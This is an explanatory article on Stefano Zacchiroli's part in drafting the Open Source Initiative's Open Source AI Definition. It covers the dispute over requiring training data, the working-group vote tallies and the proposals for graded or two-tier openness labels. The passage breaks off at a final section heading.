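# Stefano Zacchiroli and the making of the Open Source AI Definition

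## Zacchiroli, the OSI and the question of training data

The Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) is a set of criteria for deciding whether an artificial intelligence system counts as open source. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a US non-profit, released version 1.0 on 28 October 2024 after a public consultation. Stefano Zacchiroli, a computer scientist in Paris and a former OSI director, took part as a volunteer. He wanted the definition to require access to a model's training data. The OSI decided against that, and later against his fallback proposal to label systems by how open their data was, but he still endorsed version 1.0.

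The dispute goes back to an older question about software: what does someone need to have in hand in order to change a program?

### Source code and the four freedoms

Programmers write software as source code, which is text that people can read. A compiler translates that text into a binary, the sequence of machine instructions that a computer runs. Anyone with the binary can use the program, but changing it is hard because most of the names, comments and structure that made the source code intelligible are gone. To fix a fault, a programmer has to work out from the instructions what the original author meant. If she has the source code, she can edit the relevant line and compile the program again.

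The Free Software Foundation (FSF), the oldest campaigning body of the free software movement, holds that users should have four freedoms: to use, study, modify and share a program. A licence is enough to let them use and share it, but they also need the source code to study and modify it.

The Open Source Initiative, founded in California in 1998, maintains a related text, the Open Source Definition (OSD), and approves software licences that meet it. A participant in *Proprietary Data Considered Harmful to Open Source AI*, a thread on the OSI's forum, noted that the OSD descends from the Debian Free Software Guidelines. Members of Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system, use the guidelines to decide which software may go into it.

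The OSD's second point requires a program to come with source code, which must be "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program". Without that wording, a company could run its code through a scrambler, publish the illegible result and call it the source. For ordinary software the preferred form is seldom in doubt, since programmers study, edit and compile the same text.

### What counts as the source of a model

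A machine-learning model is harder to classify. Programmers write code that defines a network of arithmetic operations with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, and a procedure for setting them, called training. The code contains no rules for recognising a word or finishing a sentence. During training, a computer starts from random weights, runs an item of training data such as a text or a recording through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After a very large number of these steps, the developers stop and keep the weights, which determine how the model behaves.

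In *The Missing Third Leg*, a post on the OSI's forum, a participant named Sam described using Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, to transcribe all 18 of the online town halls that the OSI had held about its definition. OpenAI publishes Whisper's code and weights under the MIT License, which the OSI approves, so Sam needed nobody's permission. Sam could also have fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on a small set of new recordings so that it handles, say, a particular accent better. The training data was missing, apart from a list of links to third-party sources and one file of subtitles for a few dozen segments of YouTube videos. If Whisper keeps getting a name wrong, a user can correct this by fine-tuning, but nobody outside OpenAI can check which recordings caused the error or rebuild the model from scratch.

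Another participant illustrated the second of these losses with a thought experiment in the forum thread *Proposal to handle Data Openness in the Open Source AI definition [RFC]*. If every binary of PostgreSQL, an open source database, disappeared, anyone with the source code could recompile it. If every copy of the weights of Llama, a family of language models from Meta, disappeared, no one could rebuild them without the training data and code. On this view, the weights correspond to the binary, and the training data and code together correspond to the source.

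The comparison works for rebuilding but less well for modifying, because developers routinely change models by working on the weights, whereas hardly anyone changes a program by editing its binary. Readers of LWN, a news site for Linux and free software developers, argued the point in *Comments on "OSI readies controversial Open AI definition"* (2024). A commenter called kleptog thought the weights are the preferred form for most people anyway, because nobody can meaningfully review all the data, training again on the same data gives nothing new, and fine-tuning achieves just about any change a user might want. Another, paulj, described the weights as a lossily compressed form of the data, and a much better starting point than the data itself because they save computing.

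But leromarinvit objected that source code also lets a programmer take things out. To get a model that never learned from certain documents, someone has to delete them from the training data and train again. In reply, paulj said that further training can penalise unwanted output, but he conceded that users may not know what in the model they would want to remove. He thought they would have much the same trouble with the full data. Yet the full data seems easier to check, because people can search it for a name or a copied passage without reading all of it, and they cannot search weights in a comparable way.

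Having the data does not guarantee an identical copy, either. The commenter neggles cited Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator whose data set and training process are public. An attempt to recreate it exactly would probably still fail, because hardware and software libraries have changed since. This is a fair objection to promises of perfect reproduction, but there is still a case for inspecting the data, or for removing part of it and training a close equivalent. Cost limits who can do such training with the largest models, but plenty of useful models are small. Another commenter, jmspeex, said people still use a noise-reduction model he trained on a laptop CPU in 2017.

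So the OSD's phrase refers to one thing for software but two for a model. Someone adjusting a model's behaviour will usually start from the weights, but knowing what the model learned from, removing part of that, or rebuilding the model requires the training data and the training code. The two sides of the argument have different modifications in mind, and neither is simply mistaken about how models work.

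Weights are also hard to cover with a licence, the OSI's usual instrument. A software licence works because copyright covers source code. According to Zacchiroli (2024), in the Debian mailing list thread *Concerns regarding the "Open Source AI Definition" 1.0-RC2*, early drafts of the OSAID required an "OSI-approved license" for weights as well as for code. Lawyers then pointed out that there may be no applicable licence for "a matrix of floats" (decimal numbers as computers store them), and that intellectual property law might not protect one at all. The drafters switched to "OSI-approved terms", which Zacchiroli understood to mean that users must have the four freedoms whatever legal regime turns out to apply.

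Publishing only a model's weights makes it open weight but does not satisfy the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which considers that weights reveal only a fraction of the information needed for full accountability. When the OSI took up the question of how much more to require, "nobody had a clear answer" about the preferred form for modifying an AI system, as it admits in its questions and answers on *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*.

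The OSI began by restating the four freedoms. In the version from workshops in late 2023, people must be able to use an AI system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works and inspect its components, modify it for any purpose, including to change its output, and share it with or without modifications. Few people in free software would object to these freedoms, but the wording leaves open whether training data counts as a component.

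### Zacchiroli's standing at the OSI

Zacchiroli came to this question from a background in software. He has been a Debian developer since 2001 and led the project for three terms between 2010 and 2013, according to his faculty profile at Télécom Paris, the engineering school where he is a full professor of computer science. He also co-founded Software Heritage, the largest public archive of software source code. While leading Debian, he proposed that it become one of the OSI's first affiliates, the outside organisations that have a say in how the OSI is run.

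In 2014 those affiliates chose Zacchiroli for a three-year term on the OSI's board, and individual members filled the other three vacant seats for one year each, as the outgoing president reported in Phipps (2014), *OSI Board Changes 2014*.

In his candidate statement (*Stefano_Zacchiroli_2014*), Zacchiroli (2014) named the FSF, the OSI and Debian as the three "gatekeepers of the core values of our movement". He wrote that their roles overlapped but largely complemented one another. Unlike the other two, the OSI allowed whole projects to join. He valued it for political action and for open governance, which he thought an organisation needed to earn the respect of others in free software. He also wrote that the OSD was "starting to show its age" and had drifted from Debian's guidelines "for no particularly good reason", and he offered to help bring the two texts back together. Given these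 views, he had good reason to care what the OSI would call open source AI, and to prefer arguing inside its process to leaving it.

By then, however, he no longer held office there. His three years ran out in 2017, and he was not among the two candidates for the one affiliate seat up for election that year, according to the Open Source Initiative's *2017 Board of Directors Election Candidates* (2017). In February 2018, the organisers of FOSDEM, a developer conference in Brussels, introduced him as a former director in *Stefano Zacchiroli* (2018). The drafting of the OSAID began years later. In its own history of the process, the Open Source Initiative lists him under his university's name as one of more than 50 volunteers, in the working group on Meta's Llama 2. It gave a role to everyone who volunteered for one.

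Some of his frankest remarks about the process appear on LWN, under the name "zack". LWN displays no full name for the account, but several facts tie it to him, and no other person in these records fits them all. On 5 November 2024, zack wrote in *Open Source AI is open-washing by any way of looking at it* (2024) that he had taken part in the OSAID process "as a volunteer". In another comment that day, in LWN's *Comments on "OSI board AMA at All Things Open"* (2024), he disclosed that he had co-authored a statement on AI-assisted programming for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a US charity that supports free software projects. A Conservancy committee wrote that statement. Of the committee's ten inaugural members, listed in the Conservancy's *New Committee Will Investigate Copyleft Implications of AI-Assisted Programming* (2022), only Stefano "Zack" Zacchiroli also appears in the OSI's lists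 of volunteers. Another LWN commenter referred to zack as a former OSI director, and Zacchiroli greets visitors to his homepage with "Hi, I'm Zack".

### The timetable and the board's conditions

The OSI began its preparatory work with a podcast series in July 2022 and online panels that October, and concluded in a report early the next year that traditional software licensing could not cover AI systems. By its own account, the OSI then proposed to partner organisations a drafting process that would run through 2024 and finish in 2025, modelled on the one that produced version 3 of the GNU General Public License, a major free software licence. The partners all thought this too slow. They feared that "open source AI" would become a generic term with no clear meaning, and that regulators in the European Union would write a definition without the community. The board therefore set a deadline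 of October 2024. It also required that the definition have the support of AI developers, deployers, end users and "subjects" (people affected by AI decisions), and that it come with real examples of systems that pass. Public drafting opened in October 2023 under a method the OSI calls co-design, in which volunteers from many groups work on the text through workshops, working groups and public comment. The working groups met in February and March 2024, and in May volunteers started testing 13 existing systems against the drafts. That spring the OSI still planned a release candidate for June, according to its *Open Source AI Definition on the road* (2024). Zacchiroli attended a workshop on training data in Paris on 10 and 11 October, less than three weeks before the release.

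The board's condition about real examples ruled out a purely ideal definition. Meanwhile, the Software Freedom Conservancy's committee, which included Zacchiroli, was writing an ideal for programming assistants. In *SFC Announces Aspirational Statement on LLM-backed generative AI for Programming* (2024), published three days before the OSAID, the committee asked developers to identify all training data and make it publicly available under a free licence. It called this an aspiration, expressly declined to offer a definition, and judged that the public could reproduce none of the systems then available. A definition of open source programming assistants on those terms would have had no examples, and so would have failed the board's condition. Zacchiroli made a more modest request of the OSI, asking for access to the training data without requiring that all of it carry a free licence.

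## The Llama 2 working group and the decision not to require training data

By the start of 2024 the OSI had its four freedoms but no list of what a developer must publish to grant them. Months of discussion about data, licences and privacy had not produced one. So Stefano Maffulli, the OSI's executive director, and Mer Joyce of Do Big Good, the firm the OSI had hired to run the co-design, asked volunteers to examine four existing systems and vote on which components people need to exercise those freedoms.

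### Four systems and one ballot

Two of the systems, Pythia and BLOOM, came from open science projects. Pythia is a family of language models with a permissive licence, and BLOOM is a language model whose licence restricts how people may use it. OpenCV is an open source computer vision library with some machine-learning parts. Llama 2 is a commercial model from Meta with a restrictive licence and little accompanying science. In the forum thread *Report on working group recommendations*, several participants asked why the OSI was spending time on models that had no chance of passing. The OSI replied that licences were irrelevant at this stage because it only wanted to learn which parts practitioners need.

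The Open Source Initiative lists eight members in Zacchiroli's Llama 2 group, including two Meta employees, Davide Testuggine and Jonathan Torres. They were included because Joyce wanted one or two people in each group who had worked on the system or advised on it. Another member, Mo Zhou, was a Debian developer at Johns Hopkins University who later rejected the finished definition. The others came from Intel, the Apache Software Foundation, the French civil service and independent consulting.

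The ballot started from a list of components in an early version of the Model Openness Framework, a Linux Foundation project. The list ran from training code and weights to research papers and sample outputs. For each component, members judged separately whether someone needs it to use, study, modify or share the system. In the Llama 2 group, "use" meant giving the model an input and getting an output, "study" meant understanding how Meta built the model and what biases it has, and "modify" meant getting a different output. Members voted by putting their initials in a public spreadsheet.

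Joyce then added up each component's votes across all four groups and four freedoms, and compared the total with the average for all components. Components with at least twice the average were "required", those with between 1.5 times and twice the average were "likely required", and those with the average or up to 1.5 times it were "maybe required". Weights, model architecture, and the code for training and running a model came out as required. Code for preparing the data was likely required. Training datasets were only maybe required, as were testing datasets, usage documentation and research papers.

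Zacchiroli asked on the forum whether the middle categories would count as required. Joyce answered that for draft 0.0.6, which the OSI released in March, she had drawn the line below "likely required" because there was "a pretty big drop-off" in votes there. The OSI later described the line as arbitrary. The OSI wanted to see whether a definition that did not require the data would let in systems that were clearly not open source, such as Llama.

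Adding up votes across the four freedoms is a flawed method because it favors components that are useful for several of them. Weights could win votes under all four, but training data was unlikely to win many under "use" or "share", since someone can run a model or pass it on without seeing the data. A component that was indispensable for studying a model but useless for anything else would have ranked well down the list.

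### The disputed count

Nobody examined the tally closely until September 2024, when the OSI was about to announce a release candidate. Sam Johnston, the participant who had transcribed the town halls, then recounted the ballots in the Open Source Initiative's *We heard you*, a forum thread meant for collecting objections. He found these votes for requiring training datasets, shown here with the size of each group:

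| Group | Members | Use | Study | Modify | Share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Pythia | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| OpenCV | 10 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| BLOOM | 8 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| All | 32 | 6 | 15 | 6 | 1 | 28 |

The OSI's own total was 20. The difference arose because only members of the Llama 2 group could vote -1, for "not necessary", and Joyce's tally subtracted those votes from the sum for all the groups. Johnston objected that this let one group cancel votes cast in the other three. He also pointed out that one of the two Meta employees, a lawyer, had voted against requiring data every time. Another participant suggested that Meta had exploited the process.

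The numbers don't fit that theory very well. By Johnston's count, Zacchiroli had cast 49 negative votes across all the components, more than the 43 from everyone else combined. Johnston concluded in *We heard you* that "SZ" had inadvertently done the most damage to his own cause. Zacchiroli, taken aback, replied that he had consistently voted to require training data for both studying and modifying a model, and that others had outvoted him. He added that, if he remembered correctly, the Llama 2 group's single vote under "modify" was his.

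Both accounts can be true because of how Joyce added the votes. Five of the eight votes separating the two totals are under "use". A member who reasonably thought that nobody needs training data to run a model could enter -1 under "use", cancelling a vote, perhaps his own, that people need the data to study a model. Zacchiroli said that if his votes had worked like this, the voting system was "nonsense".

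Joyce explained that her team had dropped the negative option after the Llama 2 group because it made voting more complicated. Her colleague Nick wrote in *We heard you* that "Sam's analysis is correct" and that the negative votes should count as zero, and he apologised on the OSI's behalf. But the OSI said in its final report that a recount without those votes had given the same results.

Johnston's own figures support this. His 27 components average just under 20 votes, so the 28 for training datasets are about 1.4 times the average, which is still "maybe required". But the recount is weaker support for Joyce's decision about where to draw the line. Without the negative votes, preparation code has 35 votes, supporting tools 30 and training datasets 28, which is not much of a drop.

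Each side can also find support in the table. Fifteen of up to 32 voters thought that people need the data to study a model, which is close to the 50/50 split that Zacchiroli said he had seen. Only six thought that people need it to modify a model, and none of those six was in the Pythia group, even though Pythia's developers had used a public dataset.

Zacchiroli considered the voting details "mostly a distraction". He wrote that votes were a poor way to settle a technical question, and that not requiring training data was a political decision the OSI was fully entitled to make. He asked only that the OSI stop presenting the decision as the working groups' consensus. Maffulli agreed that there had been no consensus and said the split had only supplied a working hypothesis. The OSI had been less candid in June, when it described the new rule on data as a solution that "came out of the co-design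 process".

### From documentation to data information

That rule developed from a list of documents. In March and April, members of the working groups reviewed the legal terms for each required component. Zacchiroli and Victor Lu, the independent consultant, reviewed those for Llama 2 as outsiders, alongside the two Meta employees. In *Report of working group document review*, the OSI then proposed that developers publish descriptions of their training methods, the scope and origin of their data, and how they selected, labelled and cleaned it.

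Zacchiroli asked why the documentation needed a special kind of licence, when the OSD makes no such demand for software. Pam Chestek, an open source lawyer, agreed with him and wondered why documentation should be compulsory at all. Joyce answered that data is central to AI in a way it is not to software, and that the documentation was meant to account for the data because the definition did not require the datasets themselves.

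In draft 0.0.8 this became "data information". Developers had to describe the training data in enough detail that "a skilled person can recreate a substantially equivalent system" with the same or similar data, but releasing the dataset itself was optional.

Maffulli set out the reasons in June, in the Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information*. Besides copyright, privacy law, database rights and trade secrets can apply to a large dataset, and these laws vary from country to country. The developers of Pythia trained it on the Pile, a public collection of text whose hosts took it down after an allegation of copyright infringement. Sharing the Pile appears to be legal in Japan, while the position in the European Union is unclear. If the definition required the dataset, it would be unclear whether Pythia was open source only in Japan, whether it stopped being open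 source when the Pile went offline, and what would happen to the applications built on it. Some training methods never produce a dataset. In federated learning, for instance, a model learns from data that stays on many separate machines.

He also argued that a data requirement would punish the wrong people, because developers who publish their data are easy to sue. Proprietary developers may well have trained on the same questionable material, but outsiders would find that difficult and expensive to prove.

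Felix Reda, a copyright specialist and former member of the European Parliament, added what is probably the best legal argument for data information, which the Open Source Initiative reported in its update of 17 June. Open source programmers normally hold the rights to their code and can publish it, but AI developers mostly train on other people's work. EU law has exceptions that let them copy such work for text and data mining, but not put the copies online. A developer could therefore train a model legally and still break the law by publishing the dataset. Under draft 0.0.8, the developer could instead say which web pages the model was trained on, and when and how they retrieved and processed them, and leave others to collect the pages again.

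This objection also applies to Zacchiroli's more modest request. Dropping the demand for a free licence avoids the complaint that almost no large model could comply, but giving the public access to copyrighted text still means making it available, whatever the licence.

Supporters of a data requirement had two answers. One was that open source may not suit every use of AI, a view that the Open Source Initiative recorded in its 4 March update during a discussion of private data. A hospital that cannot share its records can still publish a useful model without calling it open source. The other answer came from Julia Ferraioli and the open source team at Amazon Web Services (AWS), who reopened the argument in May. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Definition* update of 27 May, they wanted developers to release either the original data or, if they could justify withholding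 it, synthetic data. Maffulli thought synthetic data was expensive and untested at scale.

In the thread Ferraioli started, *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, Zacchiroli brought up StarCoder2, a language model for writing code. Its developers had released the training data and the tools for processing it, so he thought it might satisfy everything people in the thread were asking for on training. It would still fail the draft because its licence restricted use, but he regarded that as a separate policy choice. StarCoder2 showed that releasing everything was technically feasible. The Open Source Initiative credited the comment to him in its 10 June update. It is one of the few forum posts from these months that can be tied to him by name.

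StarCoder2 shows that a model's training data can be released, but it is weaker evidence that this is possible for models in general. Programmers often attach a licence to code they publish, whereas most text on the web comes with no permission to redistribute it.

### What people lose without the data

The strongest argument for requiring data is based on the freedom to study. A participant in *Training data access* held that nobody can analyse a model's biases efficiently without the full dataset, but noted that this only requires seeing the data, not redistributing it. In Ferraioli's thread, another participant, Mark, gave the example of researchers who searched large public text collections and found that several contained parts of well-known benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. A model trained on that text may score well because the test questions were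 in its training data.

Ezequiel Lanza of Intel, who had sat in the Llama 2 group with Zacchiroli, disagreed. He doubted that releasing the data would settle worries about security or explainability, since a language model trained on a perfectly curated dataset can still make things up. He argued that people can study a model by probing it directly, and change it by fine-tuning it or by supplying extra documents with their questions. That reasonably describes what most users do, but it does not address the benchmark problem. Even if a developer states in the data information that test questions were filtered out, outsiders need the data to check.

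The second argument was about reproduction. Ferraioli wanted people to be able to rebuild a model and get statistically equivalent results, even if few would bother. Maffulli replied that nobody retrains Pythia or OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the way Debian rebuilds its packages before shipping them. He argued that people retrain to make something better. Mark cited RedPajama, a project to replicate Meta's Llama that had struggled because Meta did not disclose its dataset. Maffulli thought RedPajama supported his own view, since its developers were building a new model with a freer licence and not checking Meta's work.

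Data information also depends on reproduction. The draft required enough detail to recreate an equivalent system, and it was hard to see how anyone could judge that without trying. Josh Berkus, another participant, raised this question in June. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) was writing this requirement into its definition before it knew whether any description could meet it. In its update of 24 June, the OSI reported that students at Carnegie Mellon University would run an experiment to find out whether data information is enough.

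The third argument, controlled comparison, comes from research practice. A participant in *The Missing Third Leg* explained it using Whisper, the speech recognition model. Suppose a researcher changes Whisper's training code, trains on her own recordings and gets fewer errors than OpenAI did. She cannot tell whether her change helped or her recordings were better. To find out, she has to keep the data fixed and vary only the code.

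Developers measure progress on separate test data, and they regularly improve models without knowing what they were trained on. In its update of 3 June, the Open Source Initiative noted successful examples, including models that Intel and the Allen Institute for AI had fine-tuned from others' weights. But a test score shows only that the new model is better, not why, which is what the researcher wanted to know. This may not matter much to an engineer who just needs a working product.

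### Testing the draft on real systems

In the tests that began in May, volunteers checked the 13 systems against drafts 0.0.6 to 0.0.8. The OSI wanted to know whether a definition that left the dataset optional would include Pythia but exclude Grok, Phi and Llama. Zacchiroli reviewed Llama 2 again, with Lu and the two Meta employees.

Most of the reviewers never finished. They could not find the documents they needed, or found them scattered over several repositories and papers. The OSI still published verdicts on most of the systems:

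| Verdict | Systems |
|---|---|
| Pass | Pythia, OLMo, Amber and CrystalCoder, T5 |
| Would pass with a different licence | BLOOM, StarCoder2, Falcon |
| Fail for lack of required components | Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2, Mixtral |

Some of these verdicts are questionable. The developers of Amber and CrystalCoder certified their own models. In June the OSI said Falcon had failed because it did not share data information, yet the OSI's final report says Falcon needs only a new licence. Reviewers also worked from a checklist of components and documents, and did not try to recreate any of the systems.

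In June, Maffulli (2024) told the OSI's members in the *Members Newsletter* that the systems "we expected to be Open Source AI actually are" and that the ones expected to fail were failing. This was some reassurance that the draft did not let Llama in by accident, but it was weak evidence for leaving the data optional, because a stricter rule would have rejected Llama too. Maffulli himself noticed that developers who release their training and data-processing code also tend to release their datasets.

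He anticipated the question of why, in that case, the OSI did not require the datasets. Developers should release data wherever the law allows, he wrote in September, and the drafts were moving towards saying so, but the definition also had to work for fields such as medicine, where developers often cannot release it. Among the systems that passed, Pythia showed the practical difference most clearly. Its developers had done nearly everything Zacchiroli was asking for, but a strict data requirement could have disqualified it because somebody else took the Pile offline.

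## His proposal for separate or graded labels

Once Zacchiroli saw that the OSI would not require training data, he proposed two ways for the definition to at least distinguish models that came with their data from models that did not, but the OSI adopted neither. Writing on LWN as zack on 5 November 2024, he said he had "battled" for either a pair of terms, such as "open weight" and "open source", or a single term with a level from 1 to 4, depending on whether the training data was open, public, obtainable or private.

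He gave no dates, but he was making the case on a forum by mid-September 2024. His post is in *Proposal to handle Data Openness in the Open Source AI definition [RFC]*, a thread about a similar scheme, and the Open Source Initiative credited it to "@zack" in its update of 16 September. He wrote that he had "always been in favor of a 2-tier system", though it did not seem "politically viable for OSI". He may have proposed the four levels around October, since the OSI was using the same four classes of data at its Paris workshop that month.

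In a message to a Debian mailing list the following May, Zacchiroli (2025) wrote that Debian could reasonably debate how much data to require. But he thought it should not treat a model that comes with its data as equivalent to one that doesn't, because retraining from the full data is the most general way to modify a model.

### The four classes of training data

Anyone may copy, change and reshare open data. Tarkowski (2025), in *Data Governance in Open Source AI*, gives the maps of OpenStreetMap as an example. Anyone can view public data without logging in or asking permission, but they may have no right to republish it. His example is Common Crawl, a very large archive of web pages. People have to do something more to get obtainable data, such as pay, subscribe or ask permission, as with the image collection ImageNet. The last class, which Tarkowski and the OSI call unshareable and Zacchiroli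 calls private, is data that developers cannot legally pass on, such as patients' medical records.

Version 1.0 of the OSAID sets a different obligation for each class of training data, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*. Developers must share open data and give full details of where others can get public and obtainable data. They must describe unshareable data in enough detail that, for example, a hospital could build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records.

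The last class is not clearly defined. The OSI means data that developers cannot share "for explainable reasons", such as personal information. Tarkowski also includes data under proprietary rights, which could cover a company's trade secrets. Zacchiroli labels the class only "private", so it is unclear which he meant.

### Four models compared

Suppose four teams each release a model. They all publish their code under an OSI-approved licence and their weights on OSI-approved terms, and describe their data fully. They differ only in what they trained on. Under a strict data requirement, a team must publish all its training data under an open licence. For the two terms, the table follows Zacchiroli's September post, in which he would have reserved the OSAID name for models released with open data.

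| Training data | Strict data requirement | Two terms | Four levels | OSAID 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open (street maps) | Pass | Open source | Level 1 | Open source, if the team shares the data |
| Public (crawled web pages) | Fail | Open weight | Level 2 | Open source, if the team says where to get the data |
| Obtainable (images that require permission) | Fail | Open weight | Level 3 | Open source, if the team says where to get the data |
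| Private (patient records) | Fail | Open weight | Level 4 | Open source, if the team describes the data in detail |

Under OSAID 1.0, all four models get the same label. If the web team replaced its crawled pages with openly licensed text, it would have less text to train on and perhaps a worse model, and its label would stay the same. Under the four levels, the model would move from level 2 to level 1.

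The two-term scheme also rewards that change, but it is crude. The hospital team, which has published all its code and a full description of its data, would share the "open weight" label with Meta, which published neither the training code nor the data for Llama. The web team's label depends on where the line falls. If access to the data were enough, as in Zacchiroli's original request, the web model would count as open source, because anyone can get the crawled pages while they stay online. This case matters because developers train most large language models largely on web text.

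The four levels avoid that problem but have others. Developers often mix data from several classes, and Zacchiroli's short comment doesn't explain how to grade a mixture. If the least open item decided the level, a single licensed newspaper archive would put an otherwise open model at level 3. A model's level could also change after release. Pythia would have dropped a level or two when the Pile went offline, which is awkward but less drastic than losing the name "open source".

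Zacchiroli wanted to require data, but he would still give a level to a model whose data is private because he minded closed data less than closed code. Given enough time, programmers can rewrite a proprietary program and release it under a free licence, but nobody can do the same for some kinds of data, however much they spend. In another message to Debian in May 2025, Zacchiroli (2025) called non-open data "less nasty" for this reason, and said he hesitated to give up on using it for free software.

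### Wade's D+ and D-

Karsten Wade, who had helped review Grok for the OSI, started the thread in which Zacchiroli posted. In *Proposal to handle Data Openness in the Open Source AI definition [RFC]*, Wade suggested the label "D+" for systems released with their full training data, and "D-" for systems whose developers would release the data if they could. To earn a D-, developers would have to open everything else and have a legitimate legal or ethical reason for withholding the data. A company that had the right to release its dataset but withheld it to stay ahead of competitors would get neither label.

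Wade therefore graded developers partly on their reasons, whereas Zacchiroli's levels depend on who can get the data. In the example above, the web, image and hospital models could all earn a D-, although anyone can read the web pages and almost nobody can see the patient records. But Wade's scheme clearly excluded trade secrets, which level 4 might have allowed.

Outsiders can rarely check a developer's reasons. Wade proposed that developers certify them by publishing a completed checklist, much as open source contributors certify that they have the right to submit their code. If the answers proved false, the model would lose its licence. Shuji Sado, a long-time advocate of open source in Japan, pointed out that a company could still pass off a commercial reason as an ethical one. Another participant worried that developers might publish a different dataset from the one they used. If a whistleblower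 later exposed them, the legal status of every model built on theirs could suddenly change.

Zacchiroli shared the doubts about checking, but he didn't think they made the scheme any worse than the OSD, parts of which nobody can verify either. He liked the incentive it created, since users could criticise developers for releasing a D- system and developers who moved up to D+ could take credit for it. Draft 0.0.9 offered no such path. He still preferred to reserve the OSAID name for D+ systems, but considered Wade's version an improvement on the draft.

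Wade then withdrew the proposal, which he said he had meant as a straw man to stimulate discussion. He expected developers of D- systems to advertise "Open Source AI" and leave out the "D-", and the OSI had no trademark it could use to stop them. He also doubted that an organisation with legal worries about its data would say so publicly. He thought an exception for a few deserving cases, such as medical models, would let in many developers who simply claimed to have a good reason. He concluded that the medical models would have to make do with the labels "Open Source" and "Open Weights" for their components, which is close to Zacchiroli's two-term scheme.

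Wade's first reason is also a good objection to the four levels, since a company could drop "level 4" as easily as "D-". The objection is weaker against two separate terms, although companies already call open weight models open source. Wade's other reasons matter less for Zacchiroli's levels. Someone can check whether a dataset is available without knowing why a developer would withhold it, even if they can't be sure the developer used that dataset.

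### One label or several

The OSI had already argued against degrees of openness in June, when the discussion in Ferraioli's thread turned to models with partly restrictive licences. Chestek thought that recognising partial openness would create more opportunities for open washing, or presenting a product as open source without giving people the freedoms the term implies. According to the OSI's update of 10 June, Maffulli held that open source is binary because users either have full rights or they don't. In *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, he wrote that the OSI had faced claims to partial openness for 26 years, going back to Microsoft's Shared Source Initiative in the early 2000s.

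The binary approach has worked well for software. Someone who sees a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative (OSI) knows roughly what she may do without reading it. Regulators also need a yes or a no when deciding whether a legal exception applies. Cailean Osborne, a researcher at Oxford who had been in the Pythia group, noted in feedback to the OSI that the EU's AI Act contains exceptions for open source AI without an agreed definition of it. When version 1.0 came out, the European think tank Open Future likewise wrote in *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024) that the definition's main value was its clear stance on what is not open source AI.

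But the binary tradition doesn't determine what a model must release to count as open source. A critic in Wade's thread used the tradition to argue for requiring data. He said nobody would call a software project open source if it kept two libraries proprietary, even if it documented them very well. Like Zacchiroli, he wanted to call models released without data "open weights". And to comply with version 1.0 of the OSI's definition, developers already have to work out which of the four classes their data belongs to. Publishing the class as a level would have taken little extra work, and a regulator who wanted a yes or a no could have ignored it.

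A single label can also hide differences that people care about. In May, Danish Contractor, who had worked on BLOOM's governance, complained that people viewed BLOOM and StarCoder less favourably than Mistral's models because BLOOM and StarCoder restricted use, even though their developers had been more transparent. According to the Open Source Initiative's update of 27 May, he feared that the draft would discourage openness. His complaint was about licences, but a single label can hide differences in data too. In *The Missing Third Leg*, Sado gave the example of Japan's National Institute of Informatics, which releases its datasets. He thought it unfair that models built on them carry the same name as models whose developers disclose only the minimum about their sources.

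Sado, who generally defended the OSI's approach to data, had come to think two labels were necessary. He compared them to the GPL and the LGPL, a weaker licence with its own name that lets proprietary programs use a free library. Sam Johnston preferred a binary definition that required data, but suggested the label "Open Source AI Lite" if the OSI refused to require it. Wade described a developer who had trained a model on satellite images that anyone could download free from a government server, but that the developer had no right to redistribute. Level 2 describes this model better than a strict requirement, which would exclude it, or OSAID 1.0, which gives it the same label as a model trained on patient records.

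The Model Openness Framework, from which the working groups had taken their list of components, was a precedent for grading. It has three classes and requires open datasets only for the highest, "open science". Tarkowski reports the criticism that graded schemes like this encourage open washing, because a model such as Google's Gemma could qualify without its training data. That criticism is fair when the lowest grade requires little, but it applies less to Zacchiroli's levels. He described them as an additional qualifier, so a level 4 model would presumably still have had to meet the OSAID's other requirements, including the release of its training code.

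Mark, in Ferraioli's thread, accepted that legislators probably need one clear standard, and he wanted it to require data. But he questioned the claim in *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable* that measuring degrees of openness helps open washers, since such measurements show exactly what a company is holding back. His argument is strongest for published comparisons, which list what is missing from each model, and weaker for a bare number next to the words "open source", which is easier to overlook.

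### The Paris workshop

On 10 and 11 October the OSI and Open Future brought 18 people from 15 countries to Paris to discuss training data, which the OSI called the most contentious outcome of its process. Zacchiroli and Maffulli took part, along with people from Creative Commons, Common Crawl, Mozilla and EleutherAI, the group that developed Pythia.

The workshop participants were there to work out how people should design, license and regulate training datasets for open source AI. They started from the Open Source Initiative's position on data, so the workshop was a poor place to reopen the question of labels. Alek Tarkowski of Open Future had drafted a white paper in September, and the participants' comments on it supplied the workshop's three topics. On the first day they wrote down ideas for each of the four classes of data, then voted on which to prioritise. On the second day they split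 into three groups, one for each topic, and drafted specific proposals, with Joyce facilitating. The OSI said that the release of the OSAID did not depend on the white paper, which came out on 22 January 2025, almost three months after version 1.0 of the definition.

In the white paper, Tarkowski treats the openness of datasets as unresolved and concentrates on how to make more data available. He recommends moving from open data alone to a "data commons", where communities share some data freely and other data under conditions, such as an obligation to give improvements back. He also wants AI developers to work with the libraries, archives and communities that hold data, instead of treating everything online as raw material. He admits that few such commons have succeeded at scale and that too many conditions could shrink the supply of shared data.

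His more concrete recommendations include standards for recording where data came from, better ways for people to signal whether developers may train on their work, and institutions to look after datasets. His examples of such stewardship include Software Heritage, the archive Zacchiroli co-founded. He asks governments to buy new open datasets, require more transparency about training data, and make their own data ready for AI. The white paper uses the four classes to decide how to govern data and does not propose grading models by them.

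Tarkowski also recommends that governments require public archives of publicly available data, including data that is not open, so that it does not disappear. This would help with the problem Pythia ran into and make it easier to keep a level 2 model at level 2, but such an archive would need a legal basis for holding copyrighted text.

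## Endorsing version 1.0 and defending it in public

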